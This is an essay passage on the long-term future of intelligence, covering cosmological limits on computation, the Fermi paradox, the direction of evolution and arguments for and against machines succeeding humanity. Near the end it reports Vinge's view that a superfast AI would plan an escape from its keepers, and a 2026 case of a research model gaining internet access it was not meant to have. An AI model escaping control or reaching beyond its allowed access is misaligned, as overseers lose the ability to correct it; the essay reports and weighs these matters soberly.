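In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could continue after the stars burn out. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, and that a copy adapted to a colder environment would have the same experiences at a slower pace. At half the temperature, it would live half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each moment of experience would take half as much energy. By getting steadily colder, a society might have infinite experience using finite energy.

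Waste heat limits how much energy a society could save by running colder. The power a cold body uses falls with the square of its temperature, but the power it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it could no longer get rid of its heat. Dyson proposed that the society hibernate for part of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept.

In Dyson's example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Experience then accumulates at a rate proportional to t^(−3/4). Its total grows without limit as the fourth root of t, doubling each time the universe becomes 16 times as old. The rate of energy use falls as t^(−9/8), so the total energy used is finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need about as much energy for all future time as the Sun radiates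 in eight hours.

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that a society could not keep thinking forever by hibernating. It would need an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break with nobody awake to mend it. A finite memory also has to erase old contents to make room for new ones, and every erasure produces heat. Finally, a finite system has only a finite number of states, separated by fixed gaps in energy, and once it is cold enough it can no longer cross those gaps to keep thinking.

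Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides could be right. He accepted that the argument about energy gaps rules out eternal survival for digital life, which stores information in separate states, but thought that analog life, which uses continuous quantities, could survive. His example was an intelligent cloud of dust grains from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of states open to each grain keeps growing. This answers the argument about energy gaps, though a hibernating cloud still needs something to wake it. On his account, nothing like today's digital computers could live forever.

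Cosmic acceleration is a more serious problem for Dyson's scheme. In the late 1990s, after he made his proposal, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, apparently driven by an unknown *dark energy*. If dark energy stays constant, every observer is surrounded by a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. The horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and nothing can cool below that temperature without using energy. Dyson's society could not keep getting colder, so a finite store of energy would support only a finite amount of experience. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the philosopher Clément Vidal cites Dyson himself for the point that the scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

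In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated the most information that any civilisation could ever process. They imagined one that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light, which turn all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Because space keeps expanding, the machines can collect only a sixty-fourth of the energy now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing this by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at the horizon's temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, or roughly 400 doublings of 18 months each.

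This limit is theoretical and extremely high. Even by Krauss and Starkman's pessimistic account, beings with a metabolism like ours could last for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### The Omega Point

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that living beings could have infinite experience in a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Dyson had thought that the heat would kill everyone. He calculated that living beings could think faster as the temperature rose but could never fit infinite experience into the time left, and that even a finite amount would take infinite energy. Tipler argued that the collapse itself would supply the energy. As everything falls together, gravitational energy becomes more and more negative, which frees unlimited energy for other uses. Life would steer the collapse so that light could circle the shrinking universe infinitely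 many times before the end, allowing infinitely many thoughts in the last moments. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, a name he took from the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

Tipler went further and claimed that the laws of physics require this ending. He argued, for example, that if the universe expanded for ever, black holes would evaporate completely and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. Tipler acknowledged that the astronomer Martin Rees and many other physicists don't accept that evaporation would have this effect.

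The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating should have ended Tipler's theory, which requires the universe to collapse. Tipler agreed that endless acceleration would make the theory false, but he proposed that life would stop the acceleration. He thought it resulted from the universe having more matter than antimatter, so our descendants could cancel it by converting matter into energy for their own use. This would have to happen everywhere, including in regions our descendants can never reach, so Tipler concluded that other civilisations must exist, roughly one in each region the size of the observable universe.

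Tipler offers no observations of these civilisations. He infers them from his theory, which would be false if they did not exist. Cosmologists have not adopted his explanation of dark energy. To his credit, he said clearly what would refute him and suggested a laboratory test of whether the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang penetrates poor conductors unusually well.

### If dark energy is fading

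The arguments against Dyson and Tipler that rely on the universe's accelerating expansion are strongest if dark energy never changes, and astronomers have become less sure of that. Lea reported in June that the acceleration is real and continuing (*Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, 2026). In September, a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars added to the evidence that dark energy changes over time (Lea, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, 2026). In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) described the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey, which don't quite fit the standard theory either. Schilling mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse (*Dark energy could be fading*, 2026).

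If dark energy faded away, the horizon and its minimum temperature could disappear. Dyson's plan would then face only the older objections about alarm clocks, memory and energy gaps. If the universe instead collapsed, it would meet Tipler's basic requirement, but he would still have to show that life could survive the collapse and steer it. The limit of 10¹²⁰ bits would no longer apply as it stands, because Krauss and Starkman derived it for constant dark energy. All of these forecasts extend trillions of years or more beyond the data, so a small change in today's measurements can change the predicted ending.

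### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to shrink instead of expanding. In *The transcension hypothesis*, he argues that they move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of matter and finally into something like a black hole. He compares this to the development of an embryo, in which many details vary but the main stages always come in the same order.

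Lloyd's calculations lend some support to the idea of using black holes as computers. The larger a computer is, the longer signals take to travel between its parts. In his one-litre machine, a bit could flip billions of times before a signal crossed from one side to the other. In a black hole, a bit takes about as long to flip as a signal takes to cross, so every part can respond to every other part at each step.

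A one-kilogram black hole would perform as many operations a second as the one-litre machine, but it would store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, about as much as a few hundred large hard drives, and would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A black hole as massive as the Sun could store around 10⁷⁷ bits and would last for more than 10⁶⁰ years, but its users would have to read the answers from the radiation it gave off as it evaporated. Physicists don't know whether that is possible even in principle, because the answer depends on a theory of quantum gravity they don't yet have.

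### The silent sky

If intelligence tends to reorganise matter on a large scale, astronomers might expect to see the results. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* explains that the paradox named after him is the conflict between high estimates of the number of alien civilisations and the lack of any sign of them.

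Tipler sharpens the conflict by imagining a probe that can copy itself using material from asteroids. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, its descendants could visit every star in the galaxy within a few million years, and its builders would pay only for the first probe. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so any civilisations around them have had plenty of time to send one. Tipler also points out that nobody has seen a galaxy being taken apart.

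Astronomers have looked for less dramatic signs, such as waste heat. A shell of computers around a star would absorb visible light and give off infrared radiation, however advanced its builders were, because it would have to shed the energy it absorbed. In 2015 a team at Pennsylvania State University reported on a search of about 100,000 galaxies, none of which seemed to be turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. That search rules out the complete conversion of any of those galaxies, but it could easily have missed a civilisation that used a small part of one. In 2024 another group searched about five million stars in our own galaxy and found seven candidates, though other astronomers soon suggested that dusty background galaxies could explain at least some of them.

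Kurzweil and Tipler both conclude that we are probably alone, or nearly so. Kurzweil reasons that a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from mechanical calculators to saturating its surroundings. Any civilisation ahead of us would typically be millions of years ahead, so we should see it, and it is hard to believe that they all chose to hide. Tipler also cites the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, who put the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet with single-celled life at less than one in 10 to the power of a million. Nobody understands how intelligence evolves well enough to justify such a precise figure, but intelligence could be far more common than that and still be absent from every other galaxy we can see.

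The builders may also be on their way. If a civilisation a billion light-years away started expanding at 90 percent of the speed of light, we would first see it about 110 million years before it arrived. At 99 percent, we would have only about 10 million years' notice. The faster such civilisations expand, the less likely we are to see one at any given time, so the silence is weaker evidence against fast expansion than slow expansion.

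Smart's answer is that advanced civilisations have turned inward. He suggests looking for planets whose radio signals stop once their inhabitants develop machine intelligence, and for a shortage of planets with life in the older, inner part of the galaxy. But even one civilisation that kept expanding could be visible from far away, so his explanation works only if almost none do. He regards civilisations that don't turn inward as rare failures of development. His comparison with embryos can't establish this, because biologists have watched many embryos develop but nobody has watched a civilisation do so.

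In 2017 Sandberg and two colleagues suggested that civilisations might be waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, so a civilisation that saved its energy for the distant future might compute about 10³⁰ times as much with it. Two years later Bennett, who had worked out reversible computing, replied with Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel that this was a mistake. The universe today is full of matter far from equilibrium, which could absorb the disorder from erasing bits just as well as the cold background of space could absorb waste heat. Civilisations would therefore gain nothing by waiting.

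Civilisations may also destroy themselves, lose interest in growing, or find that turning matter into computers is much harder than the formulas imply. The silence fits each of these explanations about as well as it fits Kurzweil's belief that ours is the most advanced civilisation. It is harder to reconcile with the view that intelligence is common and nearly always fills its surroundings with visible machinery.

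## Whether the transition is progress, and whether it is inevitable

People who expect intelligence to spread from biology into matter at large often call this progress. They may mean that history has a direction, that the direction is good, or that nobody can stop the change. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, ageing has a direction and nobody can stop it, but few people call it progress. The eradication of smallpox was very good, though it might easily have failed.

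### Teilhard's ascent of mind

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, from whom Tipler borrowed the name "Omega Point", gave the best-known argument that evolution is heading towards mind. He finished *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, but the Catholic Church forbade him to publish it (Cabinet, 2017), and it came out only in 1955, the year he died.

Teilhard believed that evolution was the basic process of the whole universe and that nothing completely new could appear in it. He reasoned that since people are conscious, even molecules must have a trace of consciousness. He thought consciousness grew as matter became more complex, and he took the growth of nervous systems as proof that evolution has a direction. He believed human minds already formed a thinking layer around the Earth, the *noosphere*, and would in the end join in a supreme consciousness, Omega, while somehow remaining separate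 persons.

Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, considers Teilhard almost surely the first person to discuss technology accelerating towards superhuman intelligence. According to an essay in *Cabinet*, the future Teilhard described overlaps almost exactly with Kurzweil's. But Kurzweil relies on trends in technology, which others can check, while Teilhard relied on a spiritual or "radial" energy that no instrument detects.

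The biologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of the book as nonsense in a review that shares its title, *The Phenomenon of Man*. Teilhard had presented the book as a scientific treatise, yet he used words such as "energy" and "force" as metaphors while relying on their scientific meanings for authority. Medawar suggested that radial energy might correspond to information, since a fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, but containing more information is not the same as being more conscious.

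Medawar also noticed that Teilhard set plants aside because they have no nervous systems, passed quickly over insects, and settled on primates, whose brains had grown. Anyone who picks a lineage for its large brain will find that brains grew in it. Lists of milestones that narrow from the universe to apes have the same fault. Even if brains had grown in every lineage, they would not have to end in one supreme mind, just as trees competing for light grow taller without merging into one.

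Medawar was less convincing when he denied that complexity could be measured on the kind of scale Teilhard needed. Biologists have since found ways to measure it in particular parts of the body, so they can now test some claims about whether it rises or falls as species evolve.

### A random walk beside a wall

In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but denied that evolution drives them that way. He argued that life had to begin close to the minimum complexity needed for life, a limit he called the "left wall", so variety could spread only towards greater complexity. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts his comparison with a drunkard who staggers along a pavement with a wall on one side, and who tends to end up further from the wall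 even though he moves at random.

Suppose 1,024 lineages start at complexity 0. At every step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and half move down one, except that those at 0 cannot go lower, so half of them stay there.

| Complexity | Start | After 4 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 384 | 252 |
| 1 | 0 | 256 | 210 |
| 2 | 0 | 256 | 210 |
| 3 | 0 | 64 | 120 |
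| 4 | 0 | 64 | 120 |
| 5 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The average rises and one lineage reaches 10, although nothing favours complexity. The most common value is still 0. Gould pointed out that bacteria have likewise remained the most common form of life for 3.5 billion years, and that many lineages, especially parasites, have become simpler.

The walk also slows down. With a fixed number of lineages, the average distance from the wall grows roughly with the square root of time, so reaching twice the distance takes about four times as long. Drift can therefore explain why the most complex organisms became more complex, but in this simple form it cannot explain why change would speed up.

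Gould cited two early studies, of mammals' backbones and of the patterns on ammonite shells, that found no tendency towards greater complexity. Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, studied mammals' backbones again and included fossils. They measured how much the vertebrae differ from one another in 35 living mammals and 15 of their extinct relatives, then compared seven explanations. The random walk and the steady upward trend fitted worst. The explanation that fitted best had two jumps, one in the cynodonts, the group from which mammals evolved, and one in a large group of placental mammals that includes humans, whales and bats.

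Jones and colleagues suspect that the first jump in complexity came with a more active way of life. If so, something pushed complexity up, which counts against pure drift, but only at particular times and for local reasons. The evidence also covers only one part of the body in one branch of life.

*Beyond the Second Law* also argues against Gould that organisms can be complex in many ways, so no single scale can represent them all. Viruses make the wall hard to place, because biologists disagree about whether they are alive. Both points are fair, but the first is even more damaging to Teilhard than to Gould, because Teilhard needed a single scale with mind at the top.

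### Would intelligence evolve again?

Gould thought human intelligence depended on thousands of events that could have gone differently, including the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs' dominance. In *Life's Solution*, Simon Conway Morris (2024), a fellow palaeontologist, finds an "eerie predictability" in evolution. His evidence is *convergence*, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps carbon dioxide react with water, has evolved independently at least five times, and sperm whales and elephants have strikingly similar societies. In an interview for *Why Are We Here*, he said that a rerun of evolution would probably produce "something pretty similar to a human".

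Crows are some of the best evidence for convergence in intelligence. Their ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago, according to *Time in mind*, yet crows and great apes both plan flexibly, cope with complicated social lives and appear to remember particular past events. Cuttlefish, whose ancestors split from ours more than 550 million years ago, show similar memory with a completely different brain. But *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* notes that human-type intelligence has arisen only once.

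Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that intelligence is a single trait that could evolve repeatedly, as wings have. Researchers tend to look for abilities that people have, asking, for example, whether crows are "feathered apes". Barton and Barrett think an animal's cognition is inseparable from how it senses and moves. On this view, the similarities between crows and apes show that certain problems recur, but not that evolution is progressing towards minds like ours.

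Physical limits make some outcomes more likely than others. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) compared the shapes of 839 living species with 15,389 artificial shapes and found that life occupied only about 0.04 percent of the range. This supports Conway Morris's view that evolution has limited options. But the species consistently lacked the most irregular, complex shapes, so the limits don't favour complexity as such.

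Biologists also disagree about what a single occurrence means. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the "hard steps" model, in which intelligence arises very rarely because it needs several improbable innovations. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* proposes that the steps may have been fairly likely once the environment allowed them, for instance when the air held enough oxygen. Nobody can tell which is right with only one planet to study, and even the second view does not imply that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

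Technology could still have a direction, because engineers, unlike natural selection, have goals. Computing became cheaper because people wanted it to. The argument for a direction is therefore much stronger for the last century of computing than for the four billion years of evolution before it, though neither period gives much support to Teilhard's idea of a single ascent.

### Heirs, merger or refusal

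A clear trend can also be bad. Chaisson's figures for energy use show one of the best-measured trends in human history, yet he calls evolution "unceasing, uncaring, and unpredictable". He calculates that if the use of non-renewable energy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, waste heat alone will warm the Earth by 3 °C in about 280 years, even with all greenhouse gases captured. Whether more powerful minds would be an improvement is likewise a question about values, which growth curves don't measure.

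Moravec and Sutton would welcome machines as heirs. Moravec expected them to seek their own fortunes, like grown children, while humanity faded away like an aged parent. In his interview with Patel, Sutton said people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear, and he encouraged the first. Good parents hope their children will do better than they did, and few people wish that earlier apes had prevented humans from emerging. By that reasoning, it is unclear why humans should keep the planet for ever.

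The comparison with children leaves out that children usually share their parents' needs and feelings, and don't have to push their parents aside to grow up. We also have a say in what follows us, which the apes did not. Modis adds that "fast thinking is not the ultimate desirable quality", since the cleverest people are not usually the happiest, kindest or most trustworthy.

Kurzweil hopes that merging with machines will avoid the choice between humans and their successors. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argues that a merged civilisation would still be human, because he defines our species by its drive to go beyond its limits. But a machine with no human ancestors or feelings could have the same drive and count as human too, so the definition doesn't explain what people would keep by merging.

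Vinge thought the best outcome would be for humans to become their own successors and treat kindly anyone who stayed as they were. But he thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, and one that kept growing might eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. He also worried that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

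Others reject succession altogether. One of the best defences of this view is the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and argued that humans could reasonably take their own side. He thought loyalty to humanity does not have to be justified from a viewpoint outside it. Similarly, most people already accept that a brilliant person has no right to take a less brilliant person's home or life, however much more they would achieve with it.

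Supporters of succession can reply that this is only prejudice in favour of our own species, much like racism. This objection has some force if machines have interests, because suffering would matter as much in a machine as in a person. But that would not oblige people to make way for machines that do not yet exist. How the succession happens also matters. If everyone lived a long life and freely chose not to have children, many people would still mourn the end of humanity, but nobody would have lost anything they had a right to.

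### A civilisation that feels nothing

Suppose a machine civilisation replaces us painlessly. It proves deeper theorems than we could, repairs every fault in its bodies and settles thousands of planets, but none of its members has any experiences. Machines may be able to do all this without experiencing anything, so their abilities alone are not grounds for dismissing the case.

If things are good only because someone experiences or cares about them, a civilisation of machines without consciousness is worth nothing. Its cities would have no one to enjoy them, and its cures would relieve no pain. Replacing even one happy village with it would be a loss. The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected that premise in 1903, arguing that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Someone who agrees with him could find some value in the machines' theorems, though it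 is a much bigger step to think they could make up for the loss of every conscious life.

Moravec could answer that the case is impossible, because he thought a mind exists wherever the right pattern does. His reason for welcoming our heirs therefore depends on a theory of mind that many philosophers reject. Sutton's "age of design" would continue in this civilisation as he describes it, so his account of the great stages of history is not enough by itself to show that the next one is good.

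Merging with machines offers people less protection than it seems to. If machinery that felt nothing slowly took over a person's thinking, their experience might fade without their noticing. Chalmers considers this unlikely in his neuron-replacement argument, but if he is wrong, Kurzweil's plan could end everyone's experience.

People who share Williams's loyalty to humanity would refuse the exchange even if the machines felt as much as we do. Evidence that machines have rich and happy lives would therefore address the worry about an empty civilisation, but not the claim that living people are entitled to refuse to be replaced. There is no accepted test for such experience yet. While we wait for one, people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured. But if we hand over to machines that feel nothing, there could be nobody left who is able to notice the mistake.

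### Religion in technical dress

Some critics see the hope of leaving biology as a religious hope expressed in technical terms. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared it with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. Believers in those traditions felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected a new one soon, where they would live in perfected bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, except that software replaces the perfected body.

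In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity movement a cult and mentioned Kurzweil's hope of bringing his dead father back. He was replying to a *New York Times* article that he thought took the idea seriously because intelligent and successful people believed it. Horgan argued that he also knew intelligent Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

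The objection that the singularity resembles a religion is limited for the same reason: the resemblance can't make the idea false any more than the quality of its believers can make it true. Gould (1995) similarly wrote in *The Pattern of Life's History* that learning Marxism from his father may have made him friendlier to the theory that species change in bursts, but that this had "absolutely nothing to do with" whether the theory was true.

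The comparison is more useful as a warning about bias. Teilhard wrote that the best guarantee that something will happen is that we feel it to be vitally necessary, which closely resembles wishful thinking. Schmidhuber admitted that he wanted to live to see the convergence he predicted. Readers who know what a forecaster hopes for have a reason to check the dates and data more carefully. Horgan did this when he compared Kurzweil's optimism about the genome with ten years of disappointing medical results. Kurzweil's forecasts can be tested against such evidence, and some have succeeded while others have failed.

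### The argument from competition

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and that if one government forbids an advance, another will get it first. So he thought progress would continue even if all governments understood and feared the danger. In his interview with Patel, Sutton also called succession inevitable, partly because no organisation speaks for humanity as a whole and partly because the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power.

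Vinge did not expect safeguards to hold either. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have plenty of time to plan an escape, and rules strict enough to control it would make it less able than rivals without them, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. Modis, by contrast, assumed that people would either withhold the knowledge machines needed to overtake them or build in protections. Which of them is right depends largely on how much safeguards reduce a machine's capability, because a company has little reason to remove safeguards that reduce it only slightly.

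The argument from competition is strongest when one country or company stops alone. It is weaker when several agree to hold back and can check on one another, because each then knows that the others won't pull ahead. The argument also gives little indication of when the transition will happen. A technology could be "inevitable" whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130, but the later date would give people another century to prepare.

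Modis thinks societies restrain runaway trends without anyone planning it. From the mid-1920s, road deaths in the United States stayed close to 24 per 100,000 people a year, although the number of cars kept growing. When deaths rose in the 1960s, a public outcry followed and seat belts became compulsory. Nuclear power grew faster in the 1970s than coal, oil or gas had at the same stage, and protesters then slowed it down. He counts the slowdown in population growth as another example. He thinks campaigners were driven by these deeper forces rather than causing them.

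Road deaths have since fallen to about half the level Modis considered natural. He attributed the early part of this decline to people switching to planes, but Americans now drive considerably further per person than in 1980. Safer cars, seat belts and drink-driving laws explain the decline better, and all of them took deliberate effort. His example therefore supports restraint but not the idea that it happens by itself.

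Nuclear power is a more serious problem for Vinge's argument from competition. It had obvious economic and military value, yet its share of the world's electricity has roughly halved since the mid-1990s. Competition did not guarantee its growth, although high costs as well as public fear helped to stop it, and countries that wanted it badly kept building reactors.

Modis's cases all moved slowly enough for people to see the harm and respond. Americans had decades to count road deaths and change the rules. An intelligence explosion that took months would give people far less time to respond, and if the first serious accident were irreversible, they would have no chance to try again. Social self-regulation is therefore a better reason to expect limits on a gradual transition than on a sudden one.

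### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access. Training resumed without live internet access. This small test of the argument from competition shows that a leading company can stop for safety reasons while its rivals carry on, which a strict reading of Vinge would not predict.

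The eleven-day pause was a weak test, though, because it risked little. At the usual pace, Epoch AI's index rises only about 0.4 points in eleven days, less than a tenth of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November. A pause long enough for a rival to take a lasting lead would be much better evidence against Vinge, but nobody has tried one.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) lists Meta and SpaceX's AI division as the other defendants. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Suing five competitors together partly avoids Vinge's problem, because an order against all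 of them would not favour one over another, but developers in other countries could still continue. The court has not ruled, so for now the case shows only that organised opposition exists.

Much of the public sympathizes with that opposition. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

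People who want AI to slow down do not necessarily want it to stop, and many of them probably use it every week. Public opinion restrains a technology only when voters, courts or customers impose consequences for ignoring it, as they eventually did with cars. Opinion also varies between countries. Ipsos found in its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An American government that wanted a worldwide limit would have to persuade countries where the public is less worried.

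Vinge thought people might not be able to prevent the singularity but could influence how it began. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and he compared the singularity to an avalanche that small things can set off. He admitted that the right way to influence it might not be clear.
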